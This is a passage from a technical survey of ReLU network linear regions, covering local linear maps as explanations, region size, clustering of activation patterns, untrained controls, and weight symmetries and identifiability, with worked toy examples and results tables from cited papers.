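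Gradient times input also gives zero for both inputs and attributes the whole output to the offset. Other methods avoid this by comparing the input with a reference point outside the region. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in each input. With (0, 0) as the reference, it assigns 0.29 to x1 and 0.21 to x2, while SHAP assigns 0.35 and 0.15. Both pairs add up to the output of 0.5, but they differ because the two methods combine information from different regions in different ways. The local map doesn't require choosing a reference point or a way to combine regions, but it can't show what would happen if an input were absent.

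*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar failure in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The task was to predict how replacing one component's activations would change the model's error. Predictions from the local gradient clustered near zero and often had the wrong sign, while those from integrated gradients closely matched the measured effects.

### How far one map reaches

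Suppose an input crosses a single region boundary and switches on a neuron whose total has gradient v. If the outputs change by u per unit of the neuron's activation, each coefficient of the map changes by the product of the corresponding entries of u and v. In the toy network, the third neuron's total has gradient (1, 1) and its activation lowers the output at a rate of 1, so the coefficients drop from (1, 1) to (0, 0) at the line x1 + x2 = 1.

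Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions of a wide network to have similar maps. If they do, one region's map may approximate the network well beyond that region, but it is no longer exact there. Even a slight change to an input can cross many region boundaries.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains how gradient-based explanations can be manipulated. The network's output is continuous, but its gradient jumps at every region boundary, so an attacker can look for a tiny change to the input that barely affects the prediction but gives a very different explanation. The paper states that the difference can be made arbitrarily large. This cannot be literally true of the gradient of a fixed network, because the network has finitely many regions and the difference between any two of their linear maps is therefore bounded.

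Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured how far images lie from the boundaries of their linear regions in an MNIST classifier. All 10,000 test images lay in different regions. For the median image, changing one well-chosen pixel by 0.0053 was enough to reach a boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the usual 256 shades of grey. Nobody could see such a change, so an explanation that holds only within one region covers almost none of the variation between real digits.

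### Training for larger regions

Lee and colleagues tried to enlarge the regions by adding a penalty during training. For each neuron, the penalty is

(length of the gradient of its total)² + C · max(0, 1 − |total|),

where C sets the balance between the two parts. The first part keeps the total from changing quickly as the input moves, and the second pushes it away from zero, where the neuron would switch. Together they move region boundaries away from the training data.

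| Training | Accuracy | Linear regions containing test images | Median one-pixel change needed to reach a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0053 |
| With penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.053 |
| With penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.159 |

The penalty made the distances ten times as large without reducing accuracy, or thirty times as large with a loss of one percentage point. Nearly every test image still had its own region in the more accurate network. In the other, some similar-looking digits, such as 1 and 7, shared a region. Sharing a region need not cause errors, since one linear map can separate two classes, but it means that the region alone doesn't identify the digit.

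Finding the distances took too much computation for larger photographs, so Lee and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient of the correct class's score changed within a small range around each image. In an 18-layer network, the penalty reduced the median change by only 6 percent. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the penalty favours small gradients, and if all gradients shrink, so do the differences between them. The distances in the table don't have this problem, because multiplying a neuron's total by a constant doesn't move its boundary.

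Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, enlarged regions to find the smallest change to an input that would alter its predicted class. Such a change is a kind of explanation called a counterfactual. They compare the distance to the nearest region boundary with the distance at which the local map predicts a change of class. If the class change is closer, it is the nearest one anywhere. Otherwise, we know only that the class stays the same up to the region boundary.

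Suppose again that the toy network assigns an input to class A when its output is above 0.25. For the input (0.3, 0.4), the local map puts the class change on the line x1 + x2 = 0.75, which is 0.035 away. The nearest region boundary is farther, at 0.14, so (0.325, 0.425) must be the nearest point where the class changes. For (0.8, 0.6), the local map is constant, so it shows only that the class does not change within 0.28, the distance to the nearest region boundary.

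The next table shows how often the local map was enough to find the nearest class change for a test image.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | Training for larger regions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |

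In ordinarily trained networks, the local map almost never showed how the input would have to change for the decision to change. Training for larger regions worked very well for fully connected networks on traffic signs but failed for convolutional ones. Where it worked, the exact answers were a useful check on other methods. They showed that, for 18.5 percent of the traffic signs, a leading attack method produced changes at least 10 percent larger than necessary.

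Searching beyond the first region takes more computation. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes PICE, a method that computes all of a network's regions to produce counterfactuals with a guarantee. Its main limitation is the computation needed to find the regions. A faster version gives up exactness and gives a lower bound on the probability that the explanation is accurate.

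Training for larger regions also produces a different network. Training this way may help someone who can choose how to train a model, but it doesn't enlarge the regions where an existing model's linear maps apply.

### What the output depends on and how the network computes it

Even where the local map is exact, it doesn't show how the network computes its output. Around (0.3, 0.4), the toy network computes x1 + x2 − 0.5 with four neurons in two layers. A network with only the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) has the same map there. The outputs of the two networks depend on the inputs in the same way near this point, but the networks have different mechanisms.

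Once we multiply out the matrices, the coefficients alone don't show why one of them is zero. Each coefficient is a sum over the routes from an input to the output through active neurons, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. At (0.8, 0.6), the coefficient of x1 is zero because the route through the first neuron contributes 1 and the route through the third contributes −1. At (−0.2, −0.3), it is zero because every neuron is off.

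Some methods keep more of this information. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds a linear model for a chosen subset of the hidden neurons, so one input can have several explanations. Druc and colleagues cut the network at an intermediate layer and break its map into patterns, each with its own strength. In two older image classifiers, patterns from the last convolutional layer often picked out recognisable parts, such as a fowl's wattle or plumage. These patterns were usually easier to interpret than those from a later layer, though Druc and colleagues judged this by eye from a few images.

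To test a claim about an intermediate step, we have to change that step and observe the result. If we force the third neuron to zero at (0.8, 0.6), the output rises from 0.5 to 0.9. We can predict this from the separate weight matrices but not from the region's map, which describes only how the output changes with the inputs. However, an explanation that uses the matrices is in terms of neurons, and the region serves only to specify which neurons are on.

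## Whether regions can be grouped into meaningful units

The linear map of one region is exact, but it covers almost none of the variation between real inputs. A group of neighbouring regions with similar maps would cover more and might still describe the network closely. Black and colleagues suggest that the basic unit of meaning is such a group rather than a single region. We need to know whether trained networks contain these groups, and how to distinguish them from groups that any network would produce.

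### One image to a region

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how finely classifiers divide their own data. If n examples occupy m regions, the redundancy ratio is

(n − m)/n.

The ratio is 0 if every example has its own region and close to 1 if thousands of examples share a few regions. It is about 0.06 for the credit network in the previous section and at least 0.98 for the Fashion-MNIST network with 7,874 of its 8,000 images in one region. He and colleagues also describe the ratio as the proportion of examples that share a region with others, but that is a different quantity. If four images occupy two regions, with two images in each, the ratio is 0.5 but the proportion is 1.

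In several kinds of convolutional network trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio was almost zero. *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) treats the occupied regions as clusters, each with its own affine map. In convolutional networks like these, nearly all such clusters would contain only one data point.

He and colleagues also found a ratio of almost zero in an untrained network, because even a random division into enough small regions separates nearly all images. The low ratio is therefore not caused by training.

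Narrow networks are an exception because they have fewer possible patterns. One layer of three neurons has at most eight, so the ratio for 60,000 MNIST images must be above 0.999. With 16 neurons there are at most 65,536 patterns, so the ratio could in principle fall to zero. On CIFAR-10, the narrowest five-layer networks had ratios of around 0.1 on the 50,000 training images and 0.04 on the 10,000 test images. A smaller sample has fewer chances of two images landing in the same region, so the lower test figure doesn't mean that these networks divide test images more finely.

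Random inputs are the other exception, with a ratio above 0.8. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves distant ones large. As evidence, they found that regions measured along random directions were mostly narrower around MNIST images than around random points. But they drew the random points from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, while a typical MNIST image is about nine units from the origin. A neuron with an ordinary bias will probably stay in one state throughout such a small ball. A fairer test would use random points as far from the origin as the images.

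### Class information in the patterns

If single regions are too small, similar patterns might still belong together. He and colleagues tested this with simple algorithms that use only the on/off states. K-means divides the patterns into ten clusters, each of which then takes the digit that fits it best. K-nearest-neighbours gives each pattern the most common class among the patterns most similar to it. The results for MNIST were as follows:

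| Network | K-nearest-neighbours accuracy | K-means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

Nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels already gets about 97 percent of MNIST right, so the nearest-neighbour results on the patterns are less impressive than they look. K-means gets only a little over half right on raw pixels, so its higher scores on the patterns from four of the five networks mean that patterns of one digit lie much closer together than the images do. In DenseNet-28, neighbouring patterns nearly always belong to the same digit but don't form ten neat clusters.

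With a single hidden layer, K-means reached about 70 percent accuracy on MNIST, and nearest neighbours and logistic regression reached more than 90. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours and logistic regression reached around 50 percent with five-layer networks, about the same as the networks did. The K-means results for CIFAR-10 conflict, with about 70 percent in one experiment and at most 40 in another. The lower figure is more plausible, since clusters of patterns are unlikely to predict the class much better than the network they come from.

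These accuracies rose during training, and He and colleagues describe the untrained networks' results as poor. So training brings the patterns of one class together, which fits Özkan and Hirsch's breast-cancer experiments. But a classifier has to bring images of one class together somewhere before its output, and in the five-layer networks the last hidden layer's pattern alone predicted the class about as well as the full pattern. It is harder to show that patterns group inputs by meanings that the labels did not supply.

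### Clusters in InceptionV1 and GPT2-small

Black and colleagues looked for such meanings in InceptionV1 and in GPT2-small, a language model. GPT2-small has no exact linear regions because its neurons use a smooth variant of ReLU, but one can still record whether each neuron's total input is above zero.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" first clustered ordinary activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds densely packed groups of points and leaves out isolated ones. Most clusters seemed monosemantic. Some clusters in InceptionV1 contained activations for particular kinds of animal, and some in GPT2-small contained activations for strings of DNA or, in later layers, particular emotional states.

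Black and colleagues clustered activation patterns from GPT2-small by Hamming distance. An early layer had a cluster for "http" and "https", and a later one had a cluster of different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Other clusters contained references to figures and tables, decimal points in numbers, or spans of time. They found it mildly surprising that this worked, since the patterns leave out how strongly each neuron is active. Their explanation is that a pattern still confines the activations to a small region.

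Black and colleagues judged whether a cluster was monosemantic by reading samples from it and naming what they had in common. They don't report how many clusters passed or failed. They labelled one cluster "words followed by commas" and added, with a question mark, "conjunctive pronouns". In another, three of the five published excerpts come from the same passage of dialogue. Each word or word fragment counted as a separate point, so a cluster can look coherent because its members come from the same text. The dialogue cluster is number 777 at its layer, which implies hundreds of clusters there, and we don't know what share of the text HDBSCAN left unclustered. So even if every cluster has one meaning, it isn't clear that a few of them cover many inputs.

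A further experiment by Black and colleagues weakened the case for regions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a limited number of directions, to obtain 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT2-small. The inputs most closely aligned with a direction mostly belonged to pattern clusters with one meaning, and results for InceptionV1 were similar. If the meaning of a direction depended on the region, each direction should have run through clusters with different meanings. Black and colleagues conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

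The charts in this test show only the inputs most similar to each direction, so a second meaning among less similar inputs would not appear. Still, the result gives no reason to prefer clusters of regions to directions found by a standard method.

### What random boundaries already achieve

Random boundaries can also produce clusters of similar patterns. Take a neuron with random Gaussian weights and no bias, so that its boundary passes through the origin. Whether it separates two inputs depends only on where its weight vector points within the plane through the origin and both inputs, and all directions in that plane are equally likely. The inputs get different states if the weight vector points into either of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle φ between the inputs. Together the wedges take up 2φ of the full circle of 2π, so the probability is

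φ/π.

This is also the expected share of neurons that differ between the two patterns, in line with Özkan and Hirsch's formula for a first layer without biases. The patterns of two inputs 60 degrees apart differ in one third of the neurons on average. With 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation of that share is about 1.5 percentage points, or less than 3 degrees of angle. In a wide random layer, the share of differing neurons therefore gives a fairly accurate estimate of the angle between two inputs.

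For two inputs of length 1, the angle φ between them is nearly interchangeable with the ordinary distance between them. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that φ/π lies between the distance divided by π and the distance.

Biases change the formula only slightly. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, prove that it still holds if we append the same constant to both inputs as an extra coordinate and use the angle between these longer vectors. Suppose the weights and biases have the same spread, so that the constant is 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) point in the same direction, so without biases they would have identical patterns. With biases, the angle between (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1) is about 18 degrees, so about 10 percent of the neurons differ. Patterns can therefore retain information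 about a vector's length even though they don't record how strongly each neuron activates. This requires no learning and makes the success of Black and colleagues' pattern clusters less surprising.

Black and colleagues clustered activations at a layer and found groups with a shared meaning, then clustered the patterns those activations produce. Even random boundaries would keep similar activations together, so some of the same groups would probably reappear. A direct control would keep the activations at the chosen layer, give all later neurons random weights, and repeat the clustering of patterns. If the groups were just as coherent, the learned positions of the boundaries would have contributed nothing to their coherence. Black and colleagues compared boundary densities with those of an untrained network, but they report no such control for the clusters.

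Training can improve a network's output while barely changing most of its patterns. Chaudhari and Moura study networks with one hidden layer in which training changes only the biases. They prove that over a fixed training time, the number of neurons that change state at any training input is very likely at most a constant times √m, where m is the number of neurons. The limit on the share of neurons that change therefore shrinks as 1/√m as the layer widens. In the limit of infinite width, the network fits the data with essentially the random patterns it started with. Ordinary training also changes the weights, and the class results of He and colleagues show that it can reorganise patterns substantially. Still, good performance alone doesn't establish that a network's patterns reflect anything learned from the data.

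### Why untrained controls matter

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily coherent-looking units arise in a network that has not been trained. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Another language model then described what activated each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary. A description's score measured how well that model could use it to judge whether highlighted words in a text had really activated the entry.

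In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each occurrence of a word, and the scores fell to near chance. The descriptions therefore captured real structure, but much of it came from the text rather than from training.

Trained and random models differed more clearly in how many distinct words or word fragments activated each entry. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, entries at every layer mostly responded to one or a few.

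The experiment concerns directions, not regions, but it suggests a way to sort the evidence from GPT2-small. A cluster of decimal points may be explained by little more than the character itself and the digits next to it. A cluster of different terms for groups of patients is harder to explain without learning, because the words differ. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomised ones. For clusters of patterns, this comparison could include how many different words each cluster contains.

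### Many regions that do nearly the same thing

Large groups of regions would be easier to justify if neighbouring regions hardly differed. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, looked for evidence of this by comparing region density with what they call absolute deviation. For the segment between two inputs, this is the area between the network's actual output and a straight line joining its outputs at the two ends.

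On the toy network's line x2 = 0.2, with x1 running from −1 to 2, the output starts at 0 and ends at 0.5, and the area is about 0.31. If we add the neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) with an outgoing weight of zero, the line passes through five activation regions instead of four, but the area stays the same.

Gamba and colleagues measured absolute deviation and region density along 1,024 closed paths, each connecting a CIFAR-10 image to copies of itself shifted by up to a few pixels. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at different widths on data with 20 percent of the labels wrong. As the width grew, the test error fell, then rose until the network could just fit every training label, and then fell again. Absolute deviation was low in the narrowest networks, peaked at the same width as the test error, and then fell with it. Region density rose throughout. The widest networks therefore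 had the most regions along these paths but computed smoother functions than the networks at the peak.

Density was unreliable in other comparisons too. Training with 20 percent wrong labels raised the absolute deviation on every path in both ResNet18 and VGG8, a smaller classifier, but density rose on 95 percent of the paths in ResNet18 and on none in VGG8. Across all the training settings, the rank correlation between density and deviation on individual paths was between −0.15 and 0.27. So we can't assume that a network's function is twice as complex in an area with twice as many regions.

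Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions become more alike in very wide networks. That is the most likely explanation of their results, but absolute deviation doesn't directly measure how similar the regions are. A function whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 every thousandth of a unit stays within a thousandth of a flat line, but its neighbouring pieces have opposite coefficients. A low deviation means that one linear function predicts the outputs well along the path, which may be enough for replacing many regions with one approximate formula. Anyone who wants to read the coefficients as an explanation should compare the linear maps themselves, and in more directions than a few shifts of an image provide.

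### Which regions count as close

Any grouping depends on which regions count as close. One could measure closeness by the Hamming distance between two regions' activation patterns, the number of boundaries on the shortest path between them, or the difference between their local maps. These measures can give very different results, even in a tiny network.

Take the folding layer T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) from the second section and feed it into one more neuron, h = ReLU(T(x) − 0.5). Between 0 and 1 this network has four activation regions:

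| x | Pattern | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 101 | 2x − 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 111 | 1.5 − 2x |
| 0.75 to 1 | 110 | 0 |

The path from the first region to the last crosses three boundaries, but the Hamming distance between them is only 1 because it does not count the last neuron switching on and then off again. The first and last regions have identical maps. By Hamming distance, the first region is closer to the last than to the third, which lies between them. *The Space Between* (2025) and *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) study this effect by following a straight path through the input space and comparing it with the Hamming distances between the patterns along it.

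*Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) equates the Hamming distance with the smallest number of regions that a path between two inputs must traverse. This works for one hidden layer, where a straight segment crosses each hyperplane at most once. In deeper networks, the Hamming distance is only a lower bound on the number of crossings. The number of boundaries that the straight segment crosses is an upper bound, because another path may cross fewer. Both bounds take little computation, and if they are equal, they give the minimum number of crossings without a search. Gaines and Bi prefer the number of crossings, which makes sense for describing the partition. But this measure can mislead if we want to know which inputs the network treats alike, because it puts the two outermost regions furthest apart.

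Black and colleagues defend the Hamming distance on the grounds that similar patterns should have similar maps in expectation. For one hidden layer, we can check this. Recall that a neuron with outgoing weights u and incoming weights v changes the map by their product when it switches. The size of this change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is |u|·|v|. Suppose the outgoing weights are random, independent and zero on average. Then the changes from different neurons neither reinforce nor cancel one another on average, and the expected squared difference between two maps is the sum of

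|u|² · |v|²

over all neurons whose states differ. If all neurons have weights of similar size, this is proportional to the Hamming distance. The difference itself grows only with the square root, so 100 switched neurons typically change the map ten times as much as one.

Chaudhari and Moura's networks, whose outgoing weights all have the same size, show a similar connection during training. The Hamming distance between two inputs' activation patterns determines how differently their outputs respond to changes in the biases. While two inputs share a pattern, training changes their outputs by exactly the same amount, however far apart the inputs are.

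The main weakness of the Hamming distance is that it treats all neurons as equally important. In the toy network, the idle neuron adds 1 to the distance between regions with identical maps, and the third neuron also adds 1 between regions whose maps have coefficients (1, 1) and (0, 0). Weighting each neuron by |u|·|v| would remove the idle neuron's effect, but in a deep network u depends on which later neurons are on, so the weights would vary from region to region.

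Directly comparing local maps avoids the problem. Sattelberg and colleagues did this by replacing each map with one of ten averages per output. But the averages aren't a complete explanation without a rule for choosing among them. Their rule picks the average nearest to the input's own map, and computing that map still requires the whole network.

*On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier, 2020) proposes an exact way to group repeated regions. Two regions are equivalent if some combination of shifts, rotations and reflections carries one onto the other and turns the first region's function into the second's. The toy network's seven linear regions form five groups, because swapping x1 and x2 exchanges 1001 with 0101 and 1011 with 0111. The 1,024 pieces of the ten-layer folding network between 0 and 1 form a single group. Takai and colleagues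 compare the number of regions to the number of pixels in an image and the number of groups to the number of colours. Their definition suits networks with built-in symmetry, such as those whose output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exact copies of a region, so most networks would need an approximate version.

### Replacing the network with a few linear models

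Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, group activation patterns to build a model that people can read. They train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep network, because the student has far fewer regions. They then cluster the student's activation patterns into a chosen number of groups, called regimes. The clustering gives more weight to mismatches on neurons that are on for the input than to mismatches on neurons that are off. Each regime gets its own linear model. To explain which inputs belong to which regime, they also train a logistic regression that predicts the regime from the inputs.

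On tabular data and images, REALM was about as accurate as similar methods that imitate a deep network with several linear models. Letting the logistic regression choose the regime makes the result easier to understand and reduced accuracy only slightly. The small loss suggests that the regimes are fairly simple areas of the input space, which one might find without looking at patterns. Clustering the inputs directly into the same number of groups would be a useful comparison.

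REALM describes the original network only indirectly. Its regimes belong to the student, and Cheng and colleagues fit the linear models to the correct answers rather than to the original network's outputs, much as Aletheia does when it merges regions. For images, the linear models use features from the student's convolutional layers, and those features also need explaining.

Cheng and colleagues also analyse how the number of regimes matters in a simplified case. More regimes allow a closer approximation, but they make it more likely that a small change to an input moves it into a different regime with a different explanation. Their experiments with different numbers of regimes mostly agreed with this.

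## What depends on the choice of neurons and layer

Most of these groupings rely on the states of particular neurons. One objection is that this makes regions basis-dependent, so we might have found other regions if we had described the same network with other neurons or started from another layer. Whether that is true depends on what we measure, because rewriting a network does not have the same effect on the linear regions of the function it computes, its activation regions, and the Hamming distances between its activation patterns.

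### Rewriting a network without changing its function

Linear regions depend only on the function, so they survive any rewriting that preserves it. The table shows what happens to the other two.

| Change to the network | Linear regions | Activation regions | Hamming distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons in a layer | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | Same | Same | Same |
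| Split a neuron into copies that share its outgoing weights | Same | Same | Different |
| Replace x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | Same | Usually more | Different |

Splitting a neuron can change which regions look similar. In the toy network, the region 1101 is at Hamming distance 1 from 1111 and 2 from 1000. Replacing the third neuron with three copies, each with a third of its outgoing weight, leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the first distance to 3, while the second stays at 2. An algorithm that clusters patterns by Hamming distance could therefore give different clusters for the same function.

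The last row of the table adds a boundary. A single ReLU neuron can't pass on a negative number, so a layer that has to carry x forward unchanged can use the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). This creates two activation regions where the function has one linear region. The boundary need not be at zero, because for any number c,

x = ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x) + c.

The network can put this boundary anywhere, so its position tells us nothing about the function.

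Counting only linear regions removes such boundaries only if the cancellation is exact. That requires a special configuration of weights, as Hanin and Rolnick pointed out, so training is unlikely to produce it. If the learned outgoing weights are 1 and −0.99, the slope is 1 on one side of the boundary and 0.99 on the other. There are then two linear regions, although the second is almost as redundant as before.

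Measuring how sharply the function bends at each boundary is more informative. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes a function by the change in its slope across each boundary, measured at right angles to the boundary. The positions and sizes of these bends determine the function up to an added affine function. Where the toy network passes from pattern 1101 to 1111, the slope falls by √2. Three copies of the third neuron would each contribute a third of that drop, and an idle neuron would contribute nothing. Adding up the sizes of the bends on the straight segment between two inputs gives a measure that is the same for every network that computes the function. But this measure doesn't show how the network computes the function.

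### Why rotation is different

We can rotate a layer's activations after the ReLU and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. This changes the coordinates of the activations, but every neuron still switches at the same inputs, so the linear regions don't change.

If we rotate the totals before the ReLU and rotate back afterward, the function usually changes. Suppose two neurons have totals (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the totals by a quarter turn, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

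The only invertible linear maps that commute with ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. Suppose an invertible matrix M satisfies ReLU(Mz) = M · ReLU(z) for every z. Setting one entry of z to 1 and the rest to 0 shows that M has no negative entries. If some row had two positive entries p and q, we could set the matching entries of z to 1 and −1 and the rest to 0. In that row, the left side would then be max(0, p − q) and the right side p, a contradiction. So each row has at most one positive entry, and since M is invertible, it can only reorder and rescale. The neurons of a ReLU layer are therefore not an arbitrary choice of coordinates, as they would be in a purely linear layer.

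### Recovering neurons from region boundaries

We can often find the neurons without looking inside the network. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, do so using only the network's outputs on inputs of their choice:

1. Follow the output along many long line segments and find the points where it bends.
2. Find more bends close to each point and fit a hyperplane to them.
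3. Check whether the output also bends at distant points on the same hyperplane. If it does, the boundary is straight throughout and belongs to a first-layer neuron. Its equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor, which may be negative.
4. Follow each remaining boundary to where it crosses the boundaries of the layer already recovered. Calculate the weights between the neurons from the angles at which it bends, then repeat for the next layer.

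The fourth neuron of the toy network illustrates the last step. To the left of x1 = 0, its boundary is horizontal, so the gradient of its total is a multiple of (0, 1). Just to the right, the boundary is diagonal and the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1). Only the first neuron switches at x1 = 0, and it can change only the first component of the gradient. If we set the second component to 1 on both sides, the first component rises from 0 to 1, so the weight from the first neuron to the fourth is 1.

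The method's two main assumptions are that every activation region is a linear region of its own and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. Stargalla and colleagues note that the work covers only networks where two of their definitions of a region coincide. The toy network isn't such a network. Its output bends on the line x1 = 0 only above x2 = 0.5, because the fourth neuron is off below that. Step 3 would therefore wrongly reject the first neuron.

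Rolnick and Körding tested the method on small networks, some untrained, some trained on MNIST and some trained to memorise 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. In some networks they missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights, which is usually a sign that two boundaries didn't cross. Adding noise to the outputs would make the method fail.

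For networks that meet the assumptions, the function largely determines the neurons, so the objection that someone could have chosen different ones is much weaker. But the method also recovers neurons from untrained networks, so being recoverable is not evidence that a neuron represents anything.

Grillo and Montúfar also point out that the theorem behind the method proves uniqueness only among networks that satisfy the same conditions, so a network that violates them might still compute the same function. The theorem also leaves open which side of its boundary each neuron in the last hidden layer is active on. Grillo and Montúfar then prove more generally that, for every choice of layer widths of at least two, including the input, some positive-volume set of weights contains only settings that are unique among all settings for that architecture, up to reordering and rescaling neurons. This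 doesn't mean that most settings are unique.

### Where the function leaves a choice

The toy network's first layer happens to have the ambiguity about sides. Since ReLU(u) = ReLU(−u) + u, we can reverse all three first-layer neurons at once:

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) = ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 1.

The leftover terms, x1 + x2 − (x1 + x2 − 1), sum to 1, which the next layer's bias can absorb. The boundaries, regions and Hamming distances all stay the same, but the first neuron is now on when x1 is negative. Anyone who called it a detector of positive x1 would have to call it a detector of negative x1 in this equivalent network. REALM's clustering could also change, because it gives more weight to neurons that are on. Such exact cancellations are rare, and Grillo and Montúfar exclude them from their theorems on typical weights. If the third neuron's outgoing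 weight were −0.9, the leftover terms would depend on the input and no bias could absorb them.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four other ways in which weights can vary without changing the function:

- A neuron is never on. It has no boundary in the input space, so small changes to its weights affect no region.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never on together. The weight between them can vary slightly, but neither boundary moves.
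- Later neurons are off wherever an earlier neuron would make a difference. The earlier neuron's boundary can then move.
- The activations that reach a neuron all lie in a flat subspace of the previous layer's space. The neuron's hyperplane can turn around its intersection with that subspace, but the neuron still responds in the same way to every input.

Only the third changes activation regions in the input space. For example, take

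h = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1).

The last neuron is off unless x1 exceeds 1, so the first neuron's boundary at x1 = 0 does not affect h. Changing the formula to ReLU(ReLU(x1 + 1) − ReLU(x2) − 2) moves that boundary to x1 = −1 and leaves h the same everywhere. The inputs (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1) had different activation patterns before the change but share one after it.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out how common this is in networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. The boundary of a first-layer neuron can move in this way only if every second-layer neuron has a negative bias, a positive weight from that neuron, and negative weights from all the other first-layer neurons. With layers of five neurons and random signs, the probability of this is below one in six million. Other ambiguities are more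 common, because a second-layer neuron may be always off or always on. Their bounds imply that between 84 and 92 percent of the possible weights are unique at width five, and more than 99 percent at width ten.

A deeper network's function determines its weights less well. Grigsby and colleagues drew random weights for networks with as many inputs as neurons per layer and estimated in how many independent ways small weight changes could alter the function. The table shows the proportion of networks that reached the theoretical maximum, the number expected if there are no hidden symmetries.

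| Neurons per layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

These proportions may be too low, since the estimate can miss effects confined to small regions. Still, the low figures for five hidden layers mean that we can't assume uniqueness in a deep network, though they don't mean that most of the weights are arbitrary, because a network fails the test if a single weight is free. We also can't establish uniqueness by checking a few layers at a time. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which the first two layers together are unique, and so are the last two, but all three together are not.

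### Deep networks rewritten as shallow ones

The ambiguity is much larger if we allow a different number of layers. A simple example comes from Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both sides limit x to the range from 0 to 1. The network on the left has two hidden layers and the one on the right has one, but both switch at x = 0 and x = 1 and have the same three activation regions. You therefore can't tell from the regions alone how many steps the computation takes. With more inputs, boundaries can cross, and a bend where they cross shows which neuron is in the later layer.

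*Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) goes further and rewrites every deep ReLU network as one with three hidden layers. The first layer copies the inputs with pairs of neurons like ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and checks every inequality that bounds a region. The second layer has a neuron for each region, which outputs zero only inside that region. The third computes the linear function of every region and uses infinite negative weights to suppress all but the one for the region that contains the input.

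This rewriting preserves the linear regions but changes the activation regions. Neurons in the first layer can have only straight boundaries, so each segment of a bent boundary becomes a full line. For the toy network this gives six lines, which divide the plane into 16 activation regions instead of ten.

The new network is essentially a lookup table, with the same linear regions as the original but a completely different mechanism. Its existence doesn't show that depth is unnecessary in ordinary networks, because the construction needs infinite weights and exact cancellations. Grillo and Montúfar also prove that for most architectures, some set of weights, again with positive volume, gives functions that no shallower network of any width can compute with typical weights. Villani and Schoots ran their algorithm only on tiny networks because its running time grows exponentially with the number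 of neurons.

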